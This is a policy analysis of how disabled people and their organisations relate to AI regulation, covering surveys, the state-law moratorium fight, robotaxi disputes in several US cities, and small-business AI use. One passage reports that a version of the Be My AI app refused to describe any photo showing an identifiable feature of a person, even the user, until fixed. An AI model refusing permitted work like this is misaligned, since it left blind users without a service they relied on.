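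In most of these cases, a technology arrived inaccessible to disabled people, and advocates spent years obtaining a mandate that then didn't cover the next generation of products. Slower development might therefore help disabled people by giving regulators more time to catch up, although the major organisations don't seem to have made this argument about AI. Slower development would also delay better tools.

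### Deaf opposition to cochlear implants

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals that stimulate the hearing nerve. In June 1990 the FDA approved one for children as young as two. The National Association of the Deaf (NAD), many of whose members were people the device was meant to help, condemned the decision in 1991 as scientifically, procedurally and ethically unsound. It objected to operating on healthy children when the results were uncertain, and to the lack of consultation with deaf people. Many in the Deaf community, who capitalize the word to mark a shared language and culture, did not consider deafness an illness.

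Their opposition didn't stop the implant. More than nine in ten deaf children in the United States have at least one hearing parent, and parents decide whether a child gets an implant. In 2000 the NAD accepted implants as one option among several but still urged families to use sign language. By the end of 2019 surgeons had implanted about 65,000 devices in American children.

The NAD's members judged deafness by their own lives and did not see it as the severe loss that medical facts alone suggest. Someone relying on those facts would have expected them to campaign for anything that reduced it. Outsiders could misjudge disabled people's views on AI in the same way, so it is unsafe to infer what disabled people want from what a tool could do for them.

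### How disabled people use AI

The most detailed evidence on disabled Americans' use of AI comes from the American Foundation for the Blind, a research and advocacy charity. Its survey, *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,070 AI users with disabilities or health conditions and 665 without, and ran from July 1 to October 15, 2025. Nineteen disability organisations helped shape the questions, and people could answer online, by telephone or in American Sign Language.

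The sample doesn't represent disabled Americans. Everyone in it already used AI at least occasionally, which leaves out people who avoid it or can't use it. Silverman and colleagues also don't explain how they recruited participants. Of all respondents, 72 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, 84 percent had a job, and 79 percent were white and non-Hispanic. Blind and low-vision people made up about a third of the disabled group, far more than their share of disabled Americans. The survey also defined AI broadly enough to include Siri and automatic captions, so a high rate of use is weak evidence of how much people depend on frontier models.

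| | Disabled | Nondisabled |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI to describe images | 44% | 26% |
| Used AI captions | 43% | 39% |
| Put privacy ahead of the independence and efficiency AI offers | 36% | 43% |
| Preferred a human for technical support that involved an account number | 75% | 69% |
| Had other trouble with an automated job test, beyond time limits and computer settings | 15.4% | 4.9% |
| Reported a healthcare denial in the past two years | 27.7% | 10.8% |

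Disabled respondents and other respondents used most kinds of AI at similar rates. Image description was the main exception, and the difference was wider at work, where 32 percent of disabled respondents used it, compared with 13 percent of the others.

Disabled respondents were slightly more willing to trade privacy for AI's benefits, but their willingness depended heavily on what a company would do with their data. Among blind and low-vision people who used image description, 60 percent would rather have AI than a person read them a sensitive document if the tool did not save or share the picture, but only 16 percent would if it sent the picture to a technology company. Although a privacy rule would restrict the companies that sell these tools, it might make the tools more useful to blind people.

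Ninety-one disabled users of image description, roughly one in five, had encountered an error that hurt them or made life harder. One asked for the directions on a tube of ointment and got instructions to chew four tablets twice a day. Yet disabled users were more likely than others to call the descriptions mostly accurate (56 against 46 percent), though they were less likely to say so of captions. Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people can detect errors in captions more easily than errors in descriptions. Someone who can't see a picture has no simple way to check a description of it, so the people who rely most on image description may also overrate its accuracy.

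The figures on job tests come from only 197 people, and not all the tests used AI. Twenty-one disabled applicants reported the additional trouble shown in the table, compared with three nondisabled applicants. One blind applicant faced a test that warned against running any other program, so they closed their screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons.

The healthcare figures are harder to interpret. Among respondents who had been refused treatment or coverage, 47 percent of disabled people and 35 percent of nondisabled people suspected that AI had played a part, but they had no way to know. Disabled people also tend to need more care, so they would probably receive more refusals even if no insurer used AI.

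The survey included no question about slowing AI down. Silverman and colleagues recommend enforceable government guardrails against discrimination in hiring and health-benefit decisions, along with rules on privacy and data security. They also want more research and investment in AI for disabled people's needs, and they see no conflict between improving AI and regulating its use.

### The state-law moratorium

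Disability groups opposed a moratorium on state AI laws in the largest fight over AI regulation of 2025. The moratorium was part of a budget bill that the House passed on May 22, and it would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. If disability groups had seen themselves mainly as beneficiaries of AI development, they might have welcomed it, because it would have paused regulation rather than AI.

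Disability advocates opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. *The Proposed AI Moratorium Will Harm People with Disabilities. Here's How* (Aboulafia and Hall, 2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, argued that hiring software disproportionately screens out disabled applicants. It also argued that facial recognition often fails on people with facial differences, which can keep them from taking an exam or boarding a plane. Landlords' screening software can count medical debt against a tenant, and disabled people are twice as likely to have such debt overdue. The ADA offers some protection, but the moratorium would probably have voided newer state laws, such as an Illinois ban on discriminatory AI in employment and a Colorado law on high-risk systems. Aboulafia and Hall accepted that AI had real benefits, including in assistive technology, but thought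 state laws would let disabled people enjoy those benefits with less risk.

In its June 12 letter, *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate Opposing Ban*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) urged senators to remove the whole provision. AAPD and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), which is run by autistic people, both signed. According to the letter, automated systems had cut disabled people off from public benefits.

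The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Disability groups wanted it removed, but so did many people with more power. Forty state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers had opposed an earlier version, according to Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to the Senate to defend their states' powers, according to a Senate Commerce Committee statement. The Senate had also required states to accept the moratorium to receive some federal broadband money, which gave rural states another reason to object.

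Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main supporter, tried to save it by agreeing on a shorter version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. More than 130 organisations objected that the new text still endangered child safety laws, and Blackburn abandoned the deal. The moratorium then had no chance of passing and even Cruz voted to remove it, so the margin of the vote exaggerates how many senators disliked the idea.

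Opponents of the moratorium rarely put disability at the centre of their argument. In June Democrats published *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, which quoted an article by Dario Amodei and groups concerned with children, tenants, consumers and workers, but no disability organisation. Disability groups helped broaden the coalition, but the moratorium would almost certainly have failed without them.

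Trump then tried to achieve much the same result by executive order. In December 2025 he created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funds from states whose laws the White House considered too onerous. AAPD (2025) condemned the order as illegal but said it would strongly support a federal framework to make AI comply with civil rights law. In June 2026 a draft House bill proposed to override some state AI laws for three years. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from the office of a Massachusetts state senator, reports that lawmakers from 42 states opposed it. The draft seems less threatening to disability groups than the 2025 proposal because it concentrated on laws about developing AI models, while the laws those groups defended mostly concern how employers, insurers and landlords use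 AI.

European advocates have had less success in a similar dispute. The European Disability Forum (EDF), an umbrella body for disabled people's organisations, objected when the European Union agreed in May 2026 to loosen its AI Act and delay parts of it. According to EDF's *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities*, the changes postpone most rules on high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment and social benefits, until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. Equality bodies will no longer be able to demand documents directly from AI companies. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the changes in June, according to EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position*.

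### Positions on a frontier pause

None of the four organisations most likely to speak on the subject (the NFB, AAPD, ASAN and EDF) appears to have taken a public position on a frontier pause. Their statements deal with how people build and use AI now.

The NFB has come closest to defending AI against restrictions. One of its *2024 Resolutions* (2024) asks Congress to let blind people keep using AI to describe scenes, documents and images "without undue restrictions". It gives the example of Be My AI, an app that describes photographs. One version refused to describe any picture showing an identifiable feature of a person, even the person holding the phone, which made it useless until the developers fixed the problem. But the resolution also asks for protections to stop companies from storing or misusing the pictures. Because it objects to a particular limit on a service that blind people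 already used, it would apply much more readily to a restriction on deployment than to a pause in training new models.

In July 2025, less than two weeks after the Senate vote, the National Federation of the Blind (2025) adopted 21 resolutions on subjects from braille signs to insulin pumps, none of which mentioned AI in its title. In one, it asked Congress to make Medicare's telehealth coverage permanent because many blind people have no easy way to reach a doctor. The National Federation of the Blind (2026) passed 16 resolutions this July, two of them with AI in the title. In one of those two, it demanded that makers of AI hiring tests let blind applicants complete them with a screen reader and stop scoring eye contact and facial expressions, and it asked federal agencies for enforceable standards. In another resolution, it condemned the Justice Department for postponing new ADA rules on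 websites and apps four days before they were due to take effect.

The National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body, took a similar position in its *Statement for the Record* (2026) to a Senate subcommittee. It recognised that AI could improve disabled people's healthcare, but warned that systems could learn doctors' mistaken assumptions about disabled patients. It advised lawmakers to regulate as needed so that developers use data that includes disabled people.

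One article does claim that disability advocates oppose a slowdown. *Global AI pause threatens disability access*, published in June 2025 by the South African website Disability Connect, warns that a moratorium on AI development could set back decades of progress. An unnamed expert argues that supporters of a pause already have the tools they need, while many disabled people elsewhere are still waiting for theirs. The article credits Aboulafia and Hall, whose essay, published the day before, argued against a moratorium on state AI laws. Disability Connect seems to have mistaken this for a moratorium on AI development and so reversed their position.

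The argument could be right even if its attribution is wrong. A frontier pause would delay improvements in tools that many disabled people value. But most of the article's examples, such as live captions and navigation for blind people, already exist, and a pause wouldn't stop companies from selling them in more countries or adding more languages. The expert complains that existing tools haven't reached many disabled people, which is a distribution problem like the one the 1988 act tried to address.

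Others often speak for disabled users in this debate, including trade associations that cite deaf people in their campaigns. In *Disability, Technoethics, and Power*, Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper (2026) observe that generative AI is widely marketed as a great benefit to disabled and neurodivergent people. They accept that it may help with draining tasks such as planning assignments, but object that companies have spread it without giving the public much say. They also explore the case for refusing to use it.

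### People who build their own tools

Some disabled people now have a more direct stake in the newest models. AccessWorld's *DIY Accessibility* (2026) describes how its writer, who knows almost nothing about programming, uses AI to make accessible software. Someone can describe a program in ordinary language, and a coding agent writes it, tests it and tries to correct its own mistakes. A blind person who can't use an app may therefore be able to repair or replace it without waiting for the company that made it. The writer has found that blind people mostly use Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex for this.

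Disabled people who use AI to build software gain more clearly from frontier progress than people who need captions, because a better model can build things that last year's could not. In its second AI resolution of 2026, the National Federation of the Blind welcomes this practice and says that people who have struggled with bad interfaces for years can apply what they have learned to new software. It also makes the familiar demands that companies make their coding tools work with screen readers and train their models to write accessible code by default.

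The second demand matters because AI is also producing websites that blind people can't use. Gullo (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It*, cites an annual scan of the top million home pages. The share with detectable accessibility failures fell from 95.9 percent in 2024 to 94.8 percent in 2025, then returned to 95.9 percent in 2026. Many specialists attribute the latest rise to pages that people generate with AI and publish without checking. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but a one-year change can't establish the cause. If they are right, the same models that can help a blind person repair an app are also making more websites inaccessible.

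Eric Eggert, an accessibility specialist who is sceptical of AI, refuses to criticise anyone who uses it to remove a barrier. Mainstream companies have ignored disabled people's requests for years, and AI gives many screen reader users their first chance to solve such problems themselves. But in *Band-aid accessibility*, published in November 2026, Eggert worries that home-made versions of software will fall behind the originals, and that companies will do even less if they expect disabled people to fix things. Disabled users would then pay for access that others get free, and coding tools may become more expensive.

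## Disabled riders and drivers' unions in the robotaxi dispute

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi, usually ordered through a phone app. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American service. Robotaxis are the closest existing test of whether disabled people can defeat a restriction on AI. They already work in some cities, many blind people want them badly, and blind people's organisations lobby for them. They also have organised opponents, because they could take fares from people who drive for a living.

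### What blind riders gain

Some ride-hailing drivers have refused to take Claire Stanley, an advocacy director at the American Council of the Blind, after pulling up and seeing her guide dog, according to NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* Such refusals are illegal, but drivers can also cancel without giving a reason. Justin Salisbury, a blind man quoted in MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026), says drivers sometimes cancel on him suddenly, and he can only wonder whether his disability is why. Refusals are common enough that some guide dog users do not expect to replace their current dog when it retires, according to the American Foundation for the Blind's *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026).

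A robotaxi has no driver who could refuse a rider's service dog, and people who have never been able to drive can travel in one alone. The usual alternative is paratransit, a shared door-to-door service for disabled people. In Washington, D.C., passengers must book it at least a day ahead, and Stanley says a 20-minute trip can take an hour.

The foundation's 2025 survey on AI also asked adults with and without disabilities about self-driving vehicles. Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman (2026), in *Navigating Toward AI*, report that 74 percent of blind and low-vision participants thought it important for companies to develop them, compared with 41 percent of sighted participants. Forty-seven percent of the blind and low-vision group called it extremely important, compared with 12 percent of the sighted group. Not being able to drive probably explains much of the difference, since 83 percent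 of the blind and low-vision group didn't drive. No other disability group, including people with physical disabilities, differed markedly from nondisabled people.

Among people who had ridden in a self-driving vehicle, only 49 percent of blind riders called the experience fully accessible, compared with 75 percent of sighted riders. The difference was statistically significant, though the figure for blind riders comes from just 35 people. The results also don't reflect Waymo alone, because 41 percent of all the riders surveyed had been in a self-driving Tesla.

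Riders had trouble finding the car, which often made no sound to guide them, and getting out somewhere safe. One said they had been dropped "nowhere near my actual destination more times than I can count". A human driver can call out to a blind passenger or walk them to a door, so removing the driver takes away this help as well as the risk of being refused a ride. Twenty-two percent of disabled riders also said they couldn't afford another ride, compared with 14 percent of nondisabled riders.

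### Why many wheelchair users object

Most self-driving vehicles have no ramp or lift and no way for a passenger to secure a wheelchair without help. Of the 159 people with physical disabilities in the survey, 43 percent didn't drive, but only nine had ever ridden in a self-driving vehicle. One power wheelchair user who had tried a demonstration model explained that its ramp would work only if the car stopped beside a kerb, because a ramp lowered to street level would be dangerously steep.

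Washington approved Uber and Lyft more than a decade ago without requiring them to offer accessible rides, which Jonathan Rogers, who runs the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles, called a "big flaw". Kelly Mack, who uses both services, told NOTUS that most of the wheelchair-accessible rides she orders are canceled. Taxi companies must make 20 percent of their fleets accessible. They provided more than 166,000 wheelchair rides in 2025 and account for about 96 percent of the city's total. Wheelchair users could therefore end up worse off if robotaxis took so many ordinary fares that taxi companies closed.

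Waymo says it can't find an electric vehicle that is fully wheelchair-accessible and can carry its equipment, and points out that it doesn't manufacture cars. Rogers finds this ironic, because small taxi companies must meet the 20 percent rule even though they don't own most of their cars. In some of its 11 cities, Waymo works with local organisations that provide accessible vehicles with human drivers.

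The two groups disagree less than this might suggest. Heidi Case, a wheelchair user who campaigns in Washington, wants blind people to get robotaxi service and the law to cover wheelchair users too. The American Foundation for the Blind asked for much the same, including a growing number of accessible vehicles and, eventually, accessible robotaxis. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF, 2025) described a similar proposal for a federal law that would exempt companies from vehicle rules only if their fleets included wheelchair-accessible vehicles.

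The effect of such a rule depends on how legislators write it. If every robotaxi had to be able to carry a wheelchair, the rule would amount to a ban until someone built a suitable car. If the rule covered a company's fleet as a whole, the company could comply much sooner by adding wheelchair-accessible vans with human drivers. Under the 20 percent requirement that applies to taxis, a fleet of 200 would need 40 accessible vehicles.

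### The Washington bill

Washington, D.C., lets companies test self-driving cars only with a person inside. Waymo increased its lobbying there in 2026, according to Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026). Blind advocates were asking for robotaxis before then, and Stanley made their case at a budget hearing in June 2025, according to the American Council of the Blind's *Accessing Autonomous Vehicles*.

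On May 1, 2026, Charles Allen, who chaired the transportation committee of the Council of the District of Columbia, and two colleagues introduced the *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would have made a company test its cars in the city for at least 180 days and 250,000 miles before it applied to run a service. Each company would have been limited to 200 vehicles until the city approved a plan covering parking, empty trips and fair service across neighbourhoods. The bill required that disabled people be able to request rides through an app or website, but not that vehicles be able to carry a wheelchair.

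The bill made several concessions to drivers. It would have taxed robotaxis 15 cents a mile and delayed commercial ride services until January 2028. The city would have had to publish a study of lost jobs. After administrative costs, half the money from fees and the mileage tax would have paid for education and training for drivers at risk of losing work, and the other half would have gone to public transport.

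These concessions were small compared with what drivers stood to lose. A company would have paid $6 million for its first application and permit. Even if the programme had cost nothing to run, the drivers' half would have been $3 million, or about $86 for each of the District's roughly 35,000 gig workers. The mileage tax on a hypothetical fleet of 200 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would have added about $21 a year per worker. More companies would have brought in more money, but also more robotaxis to compete with the drivers.

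The committee held a daylong hearing on July 13. *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) reports that support came mainly from industry, business groups and community groups, and opposition mainly from unions, drivers and some advocacy organisations. Among the supporters, companies disliked the mileage tax, the limit on vehicles and the wait until 2028, while business and community groups wanted to remove the limit and the wait. The costs and delays Allen had added annoyed the bill's allies and did not win over its opponents.

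IFP, a think tank that wanted robotaxis and other vehicles to pay equal taxes, reports in its *Testimony on Washington DCs Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act* that the National Federation of the Blind also testified. Mack asked the council to require accessible vehicles so that wheelchair users wouldn't have to sue for them. Council members who wanted to help disabled residents therefore heard that the bill would give some of those residents new freedom and leave others behind again.

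In October, Janeese Lewis George, a council member and the presumptive next mayor, opposed passing a bill that year. She warned that the city faced "a jobs crisis" and that AI was likely to displace more workers (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). The bill failed in a committee vote on November 12 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

A wheelchair requirement would have united the disability groups, whose needs differed, but it probably wouldn't have saved the bill, since Lewis George's objection was about jobs. About 17,000 District residents have a vision disability, roughly half the number of gig workers. Disabled people are a sympathetic constituency, but the drivers had more to lose, because defeat might leave them with no income, whereas blind residents would still have poor transport.

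### New York, Boston and Minneapolis

In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City. She withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. A New York City Council bill to license robotaxis had seven sponsors and was still in committee, according to intro.nyc's *Licensing and use of autonomous vehicles as taxis* (2026).

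Boston's council instead considered an ordinance that would prohibit robotaxis until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs, and would then require a human operator in every car, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck and delivery drivers, campaigned for it. An adviser to the mayor's disability commission told councillors that robotaxis could help people with vision impairments travel independently, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. The committee's chair said in October 2025 that the proposal needed more work, and it does not appear to have reached a vote since. The campaign has continued in neighbouring Cambridge, where unions rallied and testified a year later, according to Petersen's *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (2026).

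Minneapolis came closer to restricting robotaxis. While Waymo was testing cars there with people behind the wheel, progressive council members proposed a rule that would start in October 2027. Every robotaxi would have to carry a licensed human monitor, paid at least the minimum wage. Supporters wanted to protect thousands of ride-hailing jobs. At a public hearing, an Uber and Lyft driver said the work helped pay for groceries, petrol and rent, while Salisbury argued that poor transport keeps disabled people out of jobs. A monitor would have put another person in the car with blind passengers and removed much of the saving that makes a driverless service worth running.

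Mayor Jacob Frey's spokesperson called the ordinance "a back door ban" that would invite the state to overrule the city, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). The council passed it and Frey vetoed it. On October 15, seven members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports that supporters plan to try again. The failed override suited blind residents who wanted robotaxis, but their testimony may have made little difference, since Frey cited safety regulation and the state's role as his reasons for the veto.

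| Place | Situation beforehand | Proposed change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | Testing only, with a person inside | Allow robotaxis | Died in committee |
| New York State | No commercial robotaxis | Allow them outside New York City | Governor withdrew it |
| Boston | No city ban | Prohibit them during a study, then require a human operator | No apparent vote |
| Minneapolis | No specific rules | Require a human monitor | Vetoed |

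In all four places, the side that wanted to change the law has so far failed. Unions succeeded when they only had to stop a bill but had more trouble passing one. Patients likewise blocked a ban on cloning research but couldn't lift President Bush's limit on stem cell funding.

Bills to expand the use of self-driving vehicles had also stalled in at least eight other states by May 2026, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) attributes this to groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions. The Teamsters' spokesperson promised to oppose any bill that lacked a human operator requirement and local control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). But most state bills fail anyway, and legislators had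 other objections. In Minnesota, both parties wanted statewide rules but couldn't agree on whether the cars were safe or how they would affect the local economy.

### Where robotaxis already run

These disputes don't cover the places that allowed robotaxis. Americans take more than half a million rides a week in self-driving vehicles across a dozen major cities, according to the Innovation Majority Institute. Many of those cities are in states that passed laws early. Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed driverless cars and stopped cities from regulating them, and Florida passed a similar one in 2019. Few drivers had reason to fight those laws, because hardly any robotaxis were carrying passengers then.

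California's decision was more contested. In August 2023 a state commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for rides at all hours in San Francisco, over the objections of city officials. Blind people were among those who spoke in favour. But the commissioners were appointed, so they didn't need the votes of the city's taxi drivers.

Cities in such states can do little more than ask for changes. San Diego's council called for more safeguards in September 2026 after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). Pennsylvania also overrides city rules, and labour groups have urged one city council to ask the legislature to reconsider.

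Robotaxis seem to have spread mainly where states decided early or where local opponents had no veto. Disabled riders' groups helped make the case for them, but they made much the same case in Washington and lost. The comparison is imperfect because Texas and Florida also have weaker unions and better weather for self-driving cars.

Blind people in San Francisco and Phoenix already benefit from robotaxis, whereas those in Washington are still hoping for a service they have never had at home. An attempt to remove robotaxis from San Francisco or Phoenix would show better than the Washington dispute how hard disabled people will fight to keep an AI product.

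### Waymo's ties to blind organisations

Blind people have featured in Waymo's publicity since it was Google's self-driving car project. In 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in one of the project's cars, and Waymo later publicised the trip as the first fully driverless ride on public roads. In 2017 it started a public education campaign whose partners included the Foundation for Blind Children, a charity in Phoenix. It has since worked with other disability organisations, which can point out problems with its cars and lend its lobbying some moral authority.

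These ties don't show that blind organisations support robotaxis because Waymo wants them to. The National Federation of the Blind was working on car travel for blind people long before Waymo sold a ride. In 2011 Mark Riccobono, now its president, drove part of the Daytona speedway course using vibrations from gloves and a seat cover to know how to steer and when to change speed. The American Foundation for the Blind supports robotaxis but published the unflattering 49 percent figure and asked Washington for requirements that go beyond what Waymo has promised. Its researchers thank the Ford Foundation, which is separate from the car company, for supporting its work on AI.

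A partnership can still affect which disabled people legislators hear from. If Waymo can choose partners whose members its cars already suit, it doesn't need to change anyone's mind. Legislators may hear a blind passenger's truthful account of a first trip alone, but they won't hear a similar account from wheelchair users, who haven't had such a trip. They could better judge a group's independence by whether it asks for anything the company has resisted.

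### How a frontier pause would differ

A frontier pause would leave existing robotaxis on the road. It might not slow their development either, since it wouldn't necessarily cover the software that drives a car. It would most likely hurt people waiting for a stronger model, who would find it harder than would-be robotaxi riders to explain what they were missing. Under an effective international pause, nobody could try the missing model anywhere, whereas a blind Washingtonian can travel to Phoenix and try the service that the council wouldn't allow.

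Disabled people who opposed an AI pause might also face less determined opponents than the Teamsters. Drivers know which jobs robotaxis threaten, while the main intended benefit of a pause, a lower risk of disaster, is spread over everyone. Unions could become determined supporters of a pause if they came to see it as a way to protect jobs, and Lewis George has already linked robotaxis to AI's wider effect on employment.

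Finally, a mandatory pause would need a new law or order, so its opponents would have the advantage that drivers' unions had in Washington, where robotaxi supporters had to win a majority for a change. Opponents of a pause would only have to prevent a majority, and they could do so with allies whose reasons were unrelated to disability.

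## Small businesses and industry-funded campaigns

Small business owners would be valuable allies for anyone trying to stop a pause, because every legislator represents some of them. David Sacks has already argued against Amodei's plan partly on their behalf. But owners will fight a restriction only if they expect it to hurt them, and survey estimates of how many use AI vary widely.

### How many small firms use AI

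According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17 to 20 percent of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The rate was 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees but below 20 percent among those with four or fewer. The rate did not change significantly among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, reports a much higher figure than the Census Bureau. In its *2025 Empowering Small Business Report* (2025), 58 percent of small firms say they use generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. The survey covered 3,870 firms with fewer than 250 employees in June 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025), so its figure is older than the Census Bureau's.

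Part of the gap comes from how the question is worded. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, found that the reported rate among manufacturers more than doubled when the wording changed. The Chamber's results are just as sensitive to wording. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) announced that 98 percent of small businesses used a tool "enabled by AI", while only 40 percent used generative AI. The 98 percent could include owners who never decided to use AI.

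The Chamber's sample may also have leaned toward larger small businesses, which use AI more. But the Census rate was only 32 percent even among firms with 100 to 249 employees, so a sample made up entirely of such firms would still fall well short of 58 percent on the Census question. The Chamber's respondents seem unusually keen on technology as well. In most states more than 30 percent of them used a platform for cryptocurrency or similar digital money, and in New Mexico 77 percent did.

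Some surveys count workers instead of firms, which usually gives a higher number. Suppose a town has nine firms with 5 workers each and one with 55, and only the large one uses AI. Then 10 percent of the firms use AI, but 55 percent of the workers have an employer that does. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026) found that half of all workers at small businesses use AI at work, but the share of those businesses that use it could be much lower. A Federal Reserve survey counted firms and found that nearly half of small employers used AI in some capacity, but according to Princeton Info's *Census Bureau*, the survey's question and population differ from the Census Bureau's.

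| Survey | Whom it counts | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, 2025–26 | Firms of all sizes | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17–20% |
| Census Bureau, 2025–26 | Firms with four or fewer employees | The same | Under 20% |
| Chamber of Commerce, 2025 | Firms with fewer than 250 employees | Generative AI | 58% |
| Chamber of Commerce, 2024 | Small firms | Any tool that AI enables | 98% |
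| Federal Reserve | Small firms with employees | AI in some capacity | Nearly half |
| Chamber of Commerce Foundation, 2026 | Workers at small firms | AI at work | Half |

Allen considers the Census survey the best source for the share of businesses that use AI. It may miss casual use, because respondents may think the question means substantial use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, but only 18 percent used it in a business function. So probably a little under a fifth of small firms use AI as part of running the business, and in many more, someone occasionally asks a chatbot for help.

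### Use and dependence

Most of this use looks shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of the firms that used AI applied it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Firms that used it in more than three functions make up about 8 percent of all firms. Workers mainly used generative AI to write, analyse documents and look things up. In a November 2025 survey of business executives that Allen describes, the most common answer was that they used AI for up to an hour a week.

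Business groups report much greater dependence. In the Connected Commerce Council's *New Study Reveals Small-Business Enthusiasm for AI* (2026), 53 percent of more than 4,000 leaders of small and medium-sized firms called AI tools critical to their success. In the Chamber's 2025 survey, 77 percent of small firms that used AI expected limits on it to hurt their growth, operations and profits. But "limits" could mean anything from a ban on bookkeeping software to a notice on a job application form. The 53 percent figure may also overstate dependence, because respondents give up nothing by calling a useful tool critical.

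The surveys would be more useful if they asked what a firm would do if it lost the tool. An owner who drafts advertisements with a chatbot could switch to a rival product or go back to writing them. A three-person shop that uses AI to answer customers in six languages might have to stop selling abroad. Only the second owner has much reason to travel to a hearing, and none of these surveys can distinguish the two. The number of business functions in which a firm uses AI is also a poor guide to how much it depends on the tool, since a translation agency might use AI for only one function and be unable to survive without it.

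A frontier pause would leave both owners with the tools they have now, so a deployment restriction would give them the strongest reason to organise. Colorado has spent more than two years arguing over a measure close to such a restriction.

### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. It would have required companies to assess their systems and explain decisions to the people affected, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* notes that the act had limited exemptions for small businesses. The main one excused employers with fewer than 50 staff from the assessments if they hadn't trained the system on their own data.

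Opponents still made small firms a large part of their case. In August 2025, TechFreedom (2025) and other policy groups argued that the act's vague definitions would raise costs and discourage AI use, particularly among small and mid-sized businesses. They asked the state to delay the act from February 2026 to August 2027 while legislators reconsidered it.

Governor Jared Polis put the act on the agenda of a special session that month. The session drew four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. Some proposals would have reduced the burden on small and mid-sized businesses, Mondaq reports, but none passed. Consumer advocates and the technology industry seemed to reach a deal on a Sunday night, but it had fallen apart by Monday morning. Legislators instead delayed the act's start date to June 30, 2026. Representative Brianna Titone,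 who withdrew as a sponsor in protest, said of the large technology companies, "They don't want to be responsible" (The Colorado Sun, 2025). The head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce thanked the bill's author for giving businesses more time, according to KUNC (2025).

The talks seem to have failed over an issue that divides small firms and AI companies. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) blames industry complaints about how much responsibility developers would bear for the effects of their systems. Oduro works for the research group Data & Society and supported the original act, but Titone's complaint is consistent with this explanation. If the developer of a biased hiring tool isn't responsible for it, the shop that bought the tool may be. A group that represented only shops might have sided with the consumer advocates.

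Colorado's legislature largely adopted the framework of a working group convened by the governor, according to National Law Review. The governor signed the bill in May 2026, less than two weeks after it was introduced. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the law replaced the 2024 act before that act took effect, and that it concentrates on notices, records and the right to challenge a decision. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objected that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

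Small-business owners had little visible part in this. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses at the first committee hearing, of whom 12 supported the bill, ten wanted amendments and one was neutral. Supporters included a disability coalition and the state's technology association. The Colorado Chamber and the American Innovators Network, a group for startups, wanted amendments, as did unions and consumer groups. The list includes no association made up only of small-business owners, though the Chamber has small businesses among its members and others may have sent written testimony.

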